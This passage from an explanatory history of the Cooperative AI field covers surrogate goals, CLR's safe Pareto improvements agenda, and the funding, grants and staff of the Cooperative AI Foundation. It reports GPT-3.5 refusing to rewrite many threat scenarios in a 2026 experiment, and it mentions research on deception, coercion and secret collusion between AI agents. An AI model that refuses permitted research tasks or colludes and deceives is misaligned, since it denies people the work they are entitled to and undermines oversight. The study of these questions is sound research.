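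The drivers never crash, but they have the same reasons to write "swerve" as they previously had to swerve. In one equilibrium, each writes "dare" one time in six. The outsider then expects to receive 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 and should be willing to pay up to that amount. The drivers share the money, which raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows.

The scheme works in almost every game in which the players have some common interest. But it requires that payments can hurt the players as much as a crash would, and that the players can always afford them. That may be realistic for companies that risk losing money, but it is less realistic when lives are at stake.

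### Tests with language models

A surrogate goal works as intended only if the AI reacts to the harmless threat exactly as it would to the real one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this when given the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money.

They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its business directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model should give in to the surrogate threat as often as it originally gave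 in to the ordinary one, and should ignore the pointless threat.

The team tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- In a three-step method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version in a separate conversation.
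- A variant of the three-step method used a model with extra training for the rewriting.

A delegate model that is told only money will be burned may refuse to give in more often. The method addresses this by running its last step in a separate conversation, where the model is given only the ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The team measured these partly with 1,216 other scenarios, in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the model's probability of preventing the burning by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

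The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than today's. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the team had usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably but may also be better at detecting that a threat is harmless.

A more important limitation is that the experiments tested only the target of the threats. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, or whether to threaten it rather than the restaurant's reputation. The results therefore suggest that developers can give a model a surrogate goal, but not that the goal would deflect threats. Oesterheld and colleagues proposed that future work measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

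They wrote that surrogate goals were meant to reduce "risks from bargaining failures", and listed "cooperative AI" among their keywords. Clifton and Conitzer were both co-authors. CLR funded one researcher's work and paid the computing costs that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover. Nearly a decade after Oesterheld's unpublished proposal, the s-risk group was still funding work on the idea, now in collaboration with Conitzer, the head of a Cooperative AI laboratory.

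### CLR's 2026 agenda

Safe Pareto improvements have become one of CLR's main research subjects. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) presented them in April as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. They can make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power or requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair. The agenda's summary opens with conflict rather than suffering, although CLR still says its overall purpose is to reduce s-risks.

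*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that AI systems may not work this out by themselves, because they may make commitments too early. It gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before they find out that the demands are incompatible. By then it may be too late to agree on a safe Pareto improvement, however intelligent the successors are.

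CLR therefore wants to see the ability to make cooperative commitments develop faster than the ability to make commitments that cause conflict. It plans to build tests and datasets for this work. It also wants to prevent AI systems, or the people who supervise them, from making commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements or weaken other parties' reasons to accept such improvements. By late 2026 it had published further plans for 2027. Clifton's 2020 agenda still influences this work, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page.

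## Who paid for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and who set it up?

The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) paid for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), and staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) helped set it up. Ruairi Donnelly held a leading position at both CERR and CLR and joined CAIF's first board. The s-risk group therefore did much more to create the foundation than to create the field.

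### The commitment of May 2021

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) did not yet exist when the *Nature* commentary announced it. Its website that year described it as "forthcoming" and listed five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Donnelly. Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield were three of the commentary's six authors.

In a short statement on the same page, CERR described itself as a Swiss nonprofit that supports research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations", and said it supported CAIF's mission. It did not mention suffering or conflict. The phrase "quality of life" fits a concern with how well future beings will live rather than how many there will be, but few readers would have guessed from it that the funder had roots in s-risk research.

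The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was more open about its own part. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* listed the $15 million among three grants and investments that CERR had made "based in part on our recommendations". The other two were an investment in Anthropic and the grant that created Conitzer's laboratory. Three CLR staff members formed a transition team to set up CAIF. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a CLR summer fellow that year, joined them later. For 2022, CLR's operations staff also planned to find a long-term way to run CAIF's operations.

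Dafoe and Hadfield became trustees on 30 June 2021, but CAIF did not become a registered charity until 12 December 2022, according to its entry on the website OpenCharities. Hammond stayed on, and since late 2023 he has led CAIF as research director, together with its managing director, David Norman.

### One network on both sides

CERR had close ties to the people who advised it. Its transparency page from 2021 lists four board members, three of whom also served on CLR's board at some point that year. CLR's board also included Tobias Baumann and Max Daniel, who had both written influential texts on s-risks.

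| Person | Role at CLR | Role at CERR (now Macroscopic Ventures) | Role at CAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Chair of the board in 2021 | Co-founder, president in 2021 | Trustee until June 2025 |
| David Althaus | Board member until December 2021 | Vice president in 2021 | None |
| Jonas Vollmer | Board member from December 2021 | Board member in 2021 | None |
| Jesse Clifton | A lead researcher in 2021 | Grantmaking officer now | Trustee since June 2025 |
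| Lewis Hammond | Summer fellow in 2021 | None | Transition team, later research director |

In December 2021, CLR had enough money to cover 8.8 months of planned spending, and it warned that it might have serious difficulty keeping up its work without CERR's continued support. So CERR was getting advice from an organisation that it funded and whose board its president chaired.

This isn't improper in itself. A funder may well prefer advice from researchers it trusts, and few people outside CLR knew much about conflict between AI systems. But CLR's recommendation wasn't an independent assessment of CAIF, and it is hard to say whether CLR persuaded CERR or gave detailed reasons for something CERR's president already wanted.

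CLR was "ambivalent" about how its advising had gone. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had not managed to compare causes and interventions systematically. Instead, it had usually looked into opportunities it learned about through its existing network.

Dafoe was close to that network. He wrote *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* with Clifton and others, and a report on American AI policy with a team that included Stefan Torges of CLR. Both texts appeared in late 2021, after CAIF was announced, though work on them may have begun earlier. CLR didn't say whether it had heard about the plan for a foundation through these ties or had proposed it.

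### The investment in Anthropic

CERR invested in Anthropic in the same month it committed money to CAIF. Anthropic named CERR among the investors in its first major funding round, which raised $124 million and was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CERR invested again in Anthropic's next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was therefore a trustee of a charity whose main donor owned part of his company. He does not seem to have benefited from CAIF's money, since its trustees are volunteers and it reported no transactions with related parties in 2023 or 2024.

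But the investment is one reason not to assume that the five prominent people on CAIF's first board had independently decided to back the new field. Donnelly came from the funder, CERR, and Amodei's company was taking CERR's money. By the end of 2021 CERR was also a donor to Dafoe's research centre, though it may have started giving only after the announcement. Only Horvitz and Hadfield have no known financial connection to CERR.

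Dafoe had led the paper that named the field, so he was an obvious choice to chair its foundation, and Amodei had worked on AI safety for years. A simpler explanation than money for their joining is that the people involved already knew one another and CERR was willing to support several of their projects at once. If so, Amodei's involvement is weaker evidence than it might seem that the name "Cooperative AI" appealed to AI companies.

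### Two claims of credit

Two organisations claimed some of the credit for CAIF in their reviews of 2021. CLR wrote that it had contributed to CERR's decision and helped to set up the foundation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded, left Oxford that year to become an independent nonprofit. It told its supporters that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had "resulted in" the foundation, as it also said in its summary of the paper.

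GovAI's claim is stronger than CLR's, since CLR claimed only to have contributed. In the same review, GovAI thanked CERR as one of its own donors but did not say that CERR had also paid for the foundation. CLR did not mention Dafoe's paper when it described the grant. Both organisations were writing partly for potential donors and employees, so each had an obvious reason to emphasise its own contribution.

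The claims are compatible. Dafoe and his co-authors had described and named a field and attracted well-known people to it, while CLR and CERR had money and a reason to spend it on cooperation between AI systems. One way to divide the credit is to ask what would probably have happened if either group had been missing.

Without the paper, CERR would probably still have funded something similar, since CLR was already planning its own field around bargaining in artificial learners. But a foundation for that field would have had a narrower subject. It might have struggled to get Horvitz or Hadfield as trustees, and it would have been hard to announce in *Nature*.

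A foundation of this size seems unlikely without CERR. GovAI had several other donors, including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, but it raised only $3.8 million in 2021 for its own work over the following years. CERR's commitment to CAIF was about four times as large. Dafoe might have found another donor for a smaller programme of grants and workshops, and the 2020 NeurIPS workshop had already taken place without CAIF.

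So the foundation's focus on Cooperative AI came mostly from the paper, while its existence and its $15 million came from CERR. It is still unclear who first suggested the foundation. Dafoe may have taken the idea to CERR and found a sympathetic donor, or CLR or Donnelly may have taken it to Dafoe, which would suggest that the s-risk group was adopting a programme that suited its purposes. Letters or emails from the five months between the paper and the announcement might settle this, but neither organisation has described that period.

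### Where CERR's money came from

Much of CERR's wealth came from FTT, a cryptocurrency token that FTX created for use on its exchange. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and became chief of staff at FTX when the exchange opened in 2019. FTX let early employees buy FTT for 5 cents a token a few weeks before public trading began at $1.

Donnelly asked to exchange $562,000 of his salary for FTT, which came to 11.2 million tokens. At his request, FTX sent them as a grant to CERR. The charity then made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX. The news service WSJ Pro Bankruptcy reported this in early 2023, after CERR had become Polaris Ventures, based on the charity's financial statements, Donnelly's lawyer and people familiar with the matter. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former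 FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises the report.

The lawyer, Jason Halperin, argued that the tokens were Donnelly's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", according to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz. He added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Mintz's version of the headline uses "employee" where the American Bankruptcy Institute's uses "insider", which suggests something closer to wrongdoing.

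Halperin is convincing about who owned the tokens, since Donnelly gave up salary for them, but doesn't explain why they became so valuable. At $1 each, 11.2 million FTT tokens would sell for $11.2 million, twenty times the salary Donnelly gave up. Most of this gain came from the low price FTX offered its early employees. But FTT had no public price when Donnelly bought it and might have become worthless.

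Ownership mattered because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and left millions of customers unable to withdraw their money. The following month, the people running the company said they would arrange for charities to return FTX's donations and would sue those that refused. If Donnelly had donated his own wages, FTX's creditors would have had a much weaker claim to the money than if FTX had made the gift. Halperin also said Donnelly had intended to give part of his income to charity since he started at Alameda in 2017, before FTX existed.

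Polaris also lost access to about $30 million in an FTX account. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to this account for a small fraction of its value. It is unclear whether he found a buyer, how much of the money Polaris got back, or whether FTX's creditors ever contested the original donation.

Some cryptocurrency news sites exaggerated the story. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reported that Polaris had sold the tokens for $1 each and made $150 million, but making that much would have required an average price of more than $13. CryptoPotato gave $150 million as the charity's total assets in early 2023, including the $30 million stuck on FTX. This is more plausible, because both sites reported that a fifth of the charity's wealth was frozen, and $30 million is a fifth of $150 million.

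An earlier version of an EA Forum wiki entry put CERR's wealth at around $550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets it could not easily sell. By July 2022 the figure was about $200 million. Such a large fall would be unsurprising if CERR still held much of its money in cryptocurrency, but the entry does not list its assets. If the 2021 estimate was right, the $15 million for CAIF was less than 3% of CERR's wealth on paper, although it may have been a much larger share of what CERR could readily spend.

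According to CryptoPotato's account of the report, most of the charity's wealth came from Donnelly's tokens. They probably also paid for much of the commitment to CAIF, though selling them at $1 each would not have covered it.

The name "Cooperative AI" did not win Donnelly over, which matters for the relabelling account's claim about funding. He donated his tokens in 2019, a year before anyone used the name. He also chaired the board of a group whose stated purpose was to reduce s-risks, so nobody needed to hide the focus on suffering from him to get the first $15 million. The name may have helped CERR find a respectable way to spend the money.

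### What CAIF has received and spent

CAIF's accounts show how much of the promised money arrived and what CAIF did with it. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* lists income and spending for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 figures cover only the six months from 1 July. In the table, "grants" are those CAIF made to others, and "employees" is the average number during the period.

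| Period | Income | Spending | Grants | Funds at the end | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £12,750 | £2,459,138 | 3 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £2,084,607 | 5 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £2,720,897 | 6 |

Over these two and a half years CAIF took in £6.8 million and spent £4.2 million, about two thirds of it on grants. It started slowly, spending less than 4% of its income in the second half of 2022. Most of that income had been promised but not yet paid. At the end of December, the month after FTX's bankruptcy, CAIF had £201,436 in the bank and was waiting for almost £2.3 million. By the end of 2023 it had £3.6 million in the bank, so the bankruptcy did not stop Polaris from paying.

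Nearly all the money came from this one donor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* attributes £1,948,409, or 99% of CAIF's income for the year, to a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* describes what appears to be the same commitment as $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures, the donor's new name, and puts that year's share at $3.0 million, again practically all of CAIF's income. CAIF did not explain how the $11.4 million relates to the original $15 million, but it may be what was left after earlier payments.

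CAIF depends on Macroscopic's funding, but most of Macroscopic's giving goes elsewhere. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, so an annual payment of $3 million to CAIF would be roughly a tenth of the total. According to its profile on the website Idealist, Macroscopic now spends up to $100 million a year on grants and investments, which is a lot for an organisation that had about $150 million in early 2023. Its early stake in Anthropic may partly explain this, because the company has grown a great deal since then, but the profile doesn't give the source of the money.

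At the end of 2024, CAIF had enough money to last about 19 months at that year's rate of spending if Macroscopic stopped giving. This was eighteen times the minimum reserve set by its policy, which is to keep at least three months of general operating costs, or about £150,000. It has also been trying to attract other donors, an aim it stated in both reports, and by 2026 it had found partners for a joint call for research. But it built up its staff, events and first grants almost entirely with money from a donor that came out of the s-risk community.

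CLR is not listed among the recipients of CAIF's grants in 2023 or 2024. In 2023, CAIF gave £10,000 to one individual and the rest to universities. Stanford received the most, £392,695, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. In 2024, the largest amounts went to the University of Michigan, the University of Washington and a new fellowship programme for doctoral students. This is some evidence against the idea that the s-risk group created CAIF as a friendlier way to raise money for itself. However, Macroscopic supports CLR directly, so CLR had little need for CAIF's grants.

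CAIF had the money to fund more research in 2024 than it did. At the end of 2023, it expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research the following year, provided it received enough good proposals. It then received just over 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total. Two more projects, worth about £170,000, were still under revision. CAIF responded by describing more precisely what it wanted to fund and by adding grants for early-career researchers. It looks as if its name and money attracted many applicants, but few whose work was what CAIF had in mind.

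### The board since 2025

CAIF's five founding trustees were still its whole board at the end of 2024. Four changes followed within about seven months:

- Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025.
- Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair in mid-May, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board at the same time. Dafoe remained a trustee.
- Donnelly resigned on 6 June, and Clifton joined the same day.
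- Thore Graepel, one of the authors of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, joined on 2 October.

CAIF did not give reasons for the resignations. Amodei had been running a rapidly growing company, which may have been reason enough to resign. CAIF had wanted to recruit new trustees since 2023, so it probably would have changed its board anyway.

Clifton, who now works for Macroscopic, replaced Donnelly on the board, so the funder still has someone there. Clifton knows the s-risk group's ideas about conflict much better than most donors' representatives would. There is no sign that Macroscopic has a formal right to the seat.

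The trustees have more say over individual grants than they used to. In 2023 staff could approve grants of less than £200,000 without them, but in 2024 the limit was £50,000. The eight universities that CAIF funded in 2023 each received more than £100,000, but only three received more than £200,000. Under the newer rule, a trustee from Macroscopic would normally help decide on grants as large as these, after a committee with outside advisers makes recommendations.

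The board now has a less varied mix of companies than it did in 2021. Dafoe and Graepel both work at Google DeepMind, and nobody from Anthropic has replaced Amodei. Horvitz of Microsoft is still listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website but not among the trustees on OpenCharities, so he may have left too. If he has, the board has five members again: two from Google DeepMind, one from the funder, Hadfield from Johns Hopkins University, and Tang.

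## How did universities and AI laboratories come to take part?

Before the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) existed, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was looking for ways to attract researchers who would not want to join CLR itself. Its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes one option, founding an academic institute attached to a university. CLR expected such an institute to be more prestigious than an independent research group but less free to choose its research, so it planned to keep some of its work outside the institute. It was considering decision theory and AI as the institute's focus and was already in contact with several universities.

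CLR does not seem to have founded its own institute, but within a year its ally CERR was funding something very similar at Carnegie Mellon University.

### FOCAL at Carnegie Mellon

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) started with $3 million from CERR and $500,000 from CAIF. Together, the gifts were nearly twice CLR's 2021 budget. Vincent Conitzer, who leads the lab, was already a prominent computer scientist. He had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2011 Duke promoted him straight from assistant to full professor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. He was then the youngest full professor at Duke.

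CLR knew Conitzer's work well. It had listed his paper with Caspar Oesterheld on safe Pareto improvements among its public research for 2020, and it later recommended that CERR make the grant for FOCAL. FOCAL closely matches the institute CLR had described, in its subject and in its ties to a university. CLR has not said whether one plan grew out of the other. If it did, CLR gained the prestige but gave up control of the research, because the lab belongs to Conitzer and his university.

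The university announced that FOCAL would study how to make AI systems cooperate with each other and with humans. CERR said it made the gift because cooperative intelligence was important. Neither the university nor CERR mentioned suffering. Conitzer said that independent AI systems did not yet interact very often, but he worried that they soon would. He was also interested in other questions in AI ethics, such as how algorithms should match organ donors with patients.

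In his talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) described the lab's main interest as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which several AI systems together produce a bad result. His example of a tragedy was a conference where every speaker gets five minutes and takes more. He thinks AI systems might avoid some of these tragedies because developers can make them very unlike people. But this difference also means that many of our intuitions about games and decisions stop working, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*.

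"Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium" (2022) studies two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma once, each seeing only a number that measures how different they are. Each program can cooperate if the number is small and betray the other if it is large. A player who submits a program that always betrays makes the two programs less alike, so the other program betrays as well, and the player gains nothing. The paper proves that this method can in principle support the same cooperative outcomes as letting the programs read each other's code. People can't use it in the same way, because nobody can measure how similarly two people will decide.

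FOCAL has also helped extend the theory of safe Pareto improvements and test surrogate goals in language models, so some of its work continues ideas from s-risk research. It runs workshops, online seminars and a programme for visiting researchers. One visitor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, now a doctoral student in Texas, had previously been a summer fellow at CLR.

CLR had also considered a separate machine-learning lab for research on multi-agent safety. For its second grant, CAIF announced $200,000 to pay for a researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, at the lab on multi-agent learning that Jakob Foerster was setting up at Oxford. There is no sign that CLR planned this lab, but soon after CAIF began, universities had counterparts to both of CLR's ideas for attracting academics.

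### The workshop of December 2020

The first event under the new name was the Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS, held online on 12 December 2020. Four of its nine organisers, Dafoe, Graepel, Bachrach and Larson, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The others were Amodei, Horvitz, Hadfield, Conitzer and the computer scientist Sarit Kraus. Five of the nine have since served as trustees of CAIF, and Conitzer and Larson now advise it.

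Amodei helped to organise the workshop before he co-founded Anthropic, so CERR's investment in Anthropic can't explain how he became interested in the subject. Horvitz and Hadfield also took part before the foundation existed. Their early involvement suggests that CAIF's founders did not have to persuade famous people to support an unfamiliar cause.

*Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), a call for papers, invited work on ten topics, including multi-agent learning, negotiation, trust and reputation, and the design of markets. Researchers had studied all of these for years, so they could take part without changing what they worked on, and they could still submit their papers to another conference or a journal afterwards.

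The invited speakers came from several fields. Peter Stone of the University of Texas discussed agents that must work as a team without coordinating beforehand, which resembles CLR's problem of agents that different companies train separately. Kraus, of Bar-Ilan University, spoke about agents that work with people, and William Isaac of DeepMind asked whether cooperation could make AI fairer. The other two speakers were Hadfield, who discussed the norms that make cooperation possible, and the political scientist James Fearon.

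Four papers received spotlight talks, on coordinating several agents, learning from other agents, and helping people. None of their titles mentions threats or conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer presented their work on safe Pareto improvements at the same workshop, but not as a spotlight talk. Most participants probably learned about Cooperative AI as research on teamwork and human–machine interaction.

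CAIF continued with online seminars in 2022. According to the foundation, the speakers that spring included Hadfield, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford and Wolfram Barfuss, who studies how cooperation arises in large groups. Sadigh and Barfuss later received CAIF grants.

### Who received the grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists the following twelve grants up to December 2024. A typical one was worth a little over $200,000 and lasted about two years.

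| Recipients | University | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Foundations of game theory for AI agents |
| Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | Learning among several agents |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | $134,175 | A contest for cooperative agents |
| Akbir Khan | University College London | £10,000 | Influencing how opponents learn |
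| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | Cooperation that designers did not plan |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | Leaders whose commitments encourage cooperation |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | Aligning AI with a group of people |
| Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
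| Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception in language models |
| Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | How cooperative norms emerge |

Most of these researchers were already working on related problems when Dafoe and colleagues introduced the name. A rough count of their earlier publications suggests that eleven of the twelve projects had at least one leader who had studied multi-agent systems or closely related subjects by December 2020. The exception was the project of Khan, a doctoral student who received the smallest grant. Among the others, Foerster had helped to develop LOLA, the learning method CLR used in its experiments. Wellman had worked on competitions between automated trading agents since about 2000, and Halpern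 had long studied what groups of agents can know.

The count is generous, because it includes voting, auctions and interaction between people and machines. If it included only research on interaction among artificial agents, it would probably fall to eight or nine. Even by that narrower count, most of CAIF's money went to people who already cared about cooperation before the field had its new name. The grants may still have changed what they worked on. Jaques and Levine, for instance, used theirs to study whether language models can negotiate, deceive and reason about other agents.

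Later grants went to a more varied group. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) awarded its first grant for early-career researchers to Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University. Hatz wants to measure how well AI systems can coerce people, an ability that is hard to separate from useful skills such as making credible commitments. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard received $213,707 to build AI tools for negotiators in humanitarian crises. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received a smaller sum to study how interacting AI agents could threaten international security.

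CLR is also on the 2025 list. Mia Taylor, a researcher there, received £74,344 to study how AI systems come to care about what happens to other agents, including out of spite. The project will test whether a model exposed to more examples of a goal is more likely to adopt that goal during later training. CAIF's money eventually reached the s-risk group, but the grant was much smaller than usual.

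### Contests

Contests let CAIF reach people who were not looking for a grant. In 2023 it ran one at NeurIPS with Google DeepMind and MIT, using Melting Pot, a set of test environments for learning agents. Entrants submitted agents that had to pursue their own goals while dealing with unfamiliar agents, which might cooperate, bargain or need to be held to a commitment. The contest attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams, although the prizes totaled only $10,000.

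The following year's contest instead used language models in Concordia, a framework for building text-based worlds. Agents in Concordia describe in words what they want to do, somewhat like players in a tabletop role-playing game. The contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Only 15 did better than the best baseline agent.

These are good numbers for a young field, but they do not measure how many entrants went on working on cooperation. People also enter contests for reasons such as the challenge and the chance to present at NeurIPS.

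### Summer schools and fellowships

CAIF has held a summer school every year since 2023, mainly for students who recently started a doctorate or hope to start one soon. It began its doctoral fellowships in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer school participants | About 50 | 46 | Over 65 | 45 |
| PhD fellowship applications | – | – | 177 | 240 |
| PhD fellows | – | – | 16 | 14 |

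Summer school attendance hasn't grown steadily, but CAIF chooses the participants, so attendance is a poor measure of demand. In 2024, 74% of participants reported that the event had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. That is encouraging, but they had all chosen to attend, and a survey taken at the time can't measure how many later pursued one.

The teaching covers much more than conflict. Talks at the 2025 school in Marlow covered subjects including online democracy, voting, security and how to evaluate groups of AI agents, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025). Participants also voted on one another's statements about the field. They broadly agreed that it is better for AI systems to be cautiously cooperative than too trusting, but disagreed about whether they will need explicit rules for when to cooperate.

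Ideas from s-risk research also appear there. Oesterheld, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spoke at the Toronto school in August 2026 about how agents can avoid making incompatible demands. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports that Sauerberg and three others won the prize for best project. They studied whether changing what two bargainers know could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

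The fellowships are more competitive. CAIF initially offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees, according to its *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*. Eight of the first 16 fellows received the full funding package, and the other eight received other benefits. CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) puts the number of applicants at 177, but its annual report gives 150. The larger figure fits better with CAIF's later statement that applications rose by 35% to 240.

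CAIF judged only 30% of applications in the first round of fellowships to be both relevant and of high quality. Most applications for its 2024 research grants were not what it wanted either.

At first, the fellowship mostly helped people whom CAIF could easily have found without it. Half of the first 16 fellows already had close links to the organisations in this history:

- Six had a supervisor whose research CAIF had funded. Two of these were Conitzer's students at FOCAL.
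- Chandler Smith was working for CAIF as a research engineer and had collaborated with Jesse Clifton.
- Sauerberg had spent time at both CLR and FOCAL.

Among the 14 fellows for 2026, only three had a supervisor with a CAIF grant, and none mentioned having worked at CAIF, CLR or FOCAL. This suggests that CAIF is reaching further beyond its original network. Some of the new fellows study secret cooperation between AI agents, tools for group discussion, or how people develop social norms. But the money is more concentrated than before. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), only fellows who ranked in the top 1% of applicants receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. Taken literally, the top 1% would be two or three people.

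CAIF has also paid existing training programmes to include cooperative AI. In 2025 it supported a track for up to six people in the fellowship run by PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. It also partnered with MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

In early 2026 CAIF helped fund a three-month fellowship in Cape Town, run by AI Safety South Africa. Other funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term future. The fellowship had ten places and accepted about one applicant in a hundred, according to CAIF's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Conitzer was one of the mentors, and one fellow, Akash Kundu, studied the similarity-based cooperation that Conitzer and Oesterheld had helped develop.

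### People from AI companies

Most of the people from AI companies who have taken part work at Google DeepMind. Two trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Dafoe and Graepel, have positions there, as do three of its seven advisers, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques. CAIF also lists Noam Brown of OpenAI as an adviser and Horvitz of Microsoft as a trustee. The other three advisers, Conitzer, Foerster and Larson, work at universities. Akbir Khan, whose research CAIF funded when he was a student, now works at Anthropic and is a CAIF affiliate.

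The authorship of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* explains DeepMind's prominence. Seven of the eight people who wrote it worked at DeepMind at the time, and five of the eight now have a role at CAIF. These researchers were continuing their own project with money from a new source. OpenAI's only link is one adviser.

None of this shows that the companies changed how they build AI systems. At the end of 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) still planned to show that its subject was relevant to company laboratories before starting more practical collaboration. The following year, CAIF (2024) wrote in its strategy that academia, AI companies and governments all paid limited attention to cooperative AI. It estimated that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity went into understanding and improving how AI systems interact. CAIF had an interest in describing its field as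 neglected, because that is an argument for funding it, but it probably wouldn't have written this if it thought the companies were already convinced.

### What CAIF cannot yet measure

CAIF published its first impact report in March 2025. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who oversaw CAIF's research and grants, acknowledged that the report mostly described what CAIF had done and why it expected this to help. Tilli (2025) explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of CAIF's funded projects were still under way and that its work usually takes years to produce measurable results. In 2023, CAIF had judged its success mainly by whether it completed its planned activities.

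The hardest thing to measure is what would have happened without CAIF. It aims to support improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that would otherwise have been unlikely, and it asks whether somebody would do the work in each research area anyway. Participant surveys can't show this. A list of grantees' papers can't either, because most grantees were experienced researchers who could apply for money elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation, for example, supported the original paper on safe Pareto improvements before CAIF had made any grants. CAIF's effect is clearer at Oxford, where its grant allowed Foerster's lab to hire its first postdoctoral researcher.

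By 2026 CAIF was reconsidering its plans more fundamentally, as AI agents were entering everyday use much sooner than it had expected when it began. It wrote in a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), that its activities, research priorities and even its understanding of "what cooperative AI means" might have to change. It also wanted the new chief executive to find more sources of funding. It chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at the British government's AI Security Institute and was due to start in October (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

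## How did the agenda widen from conflict to multi-agent risk?

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in which conflict was one danger among many. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classified the risks that appear, or get much worse, when several AI systems interact. They left out any risk that a single system could pose in much the same way, including the risk that an AI doesn't do what its operator intends.

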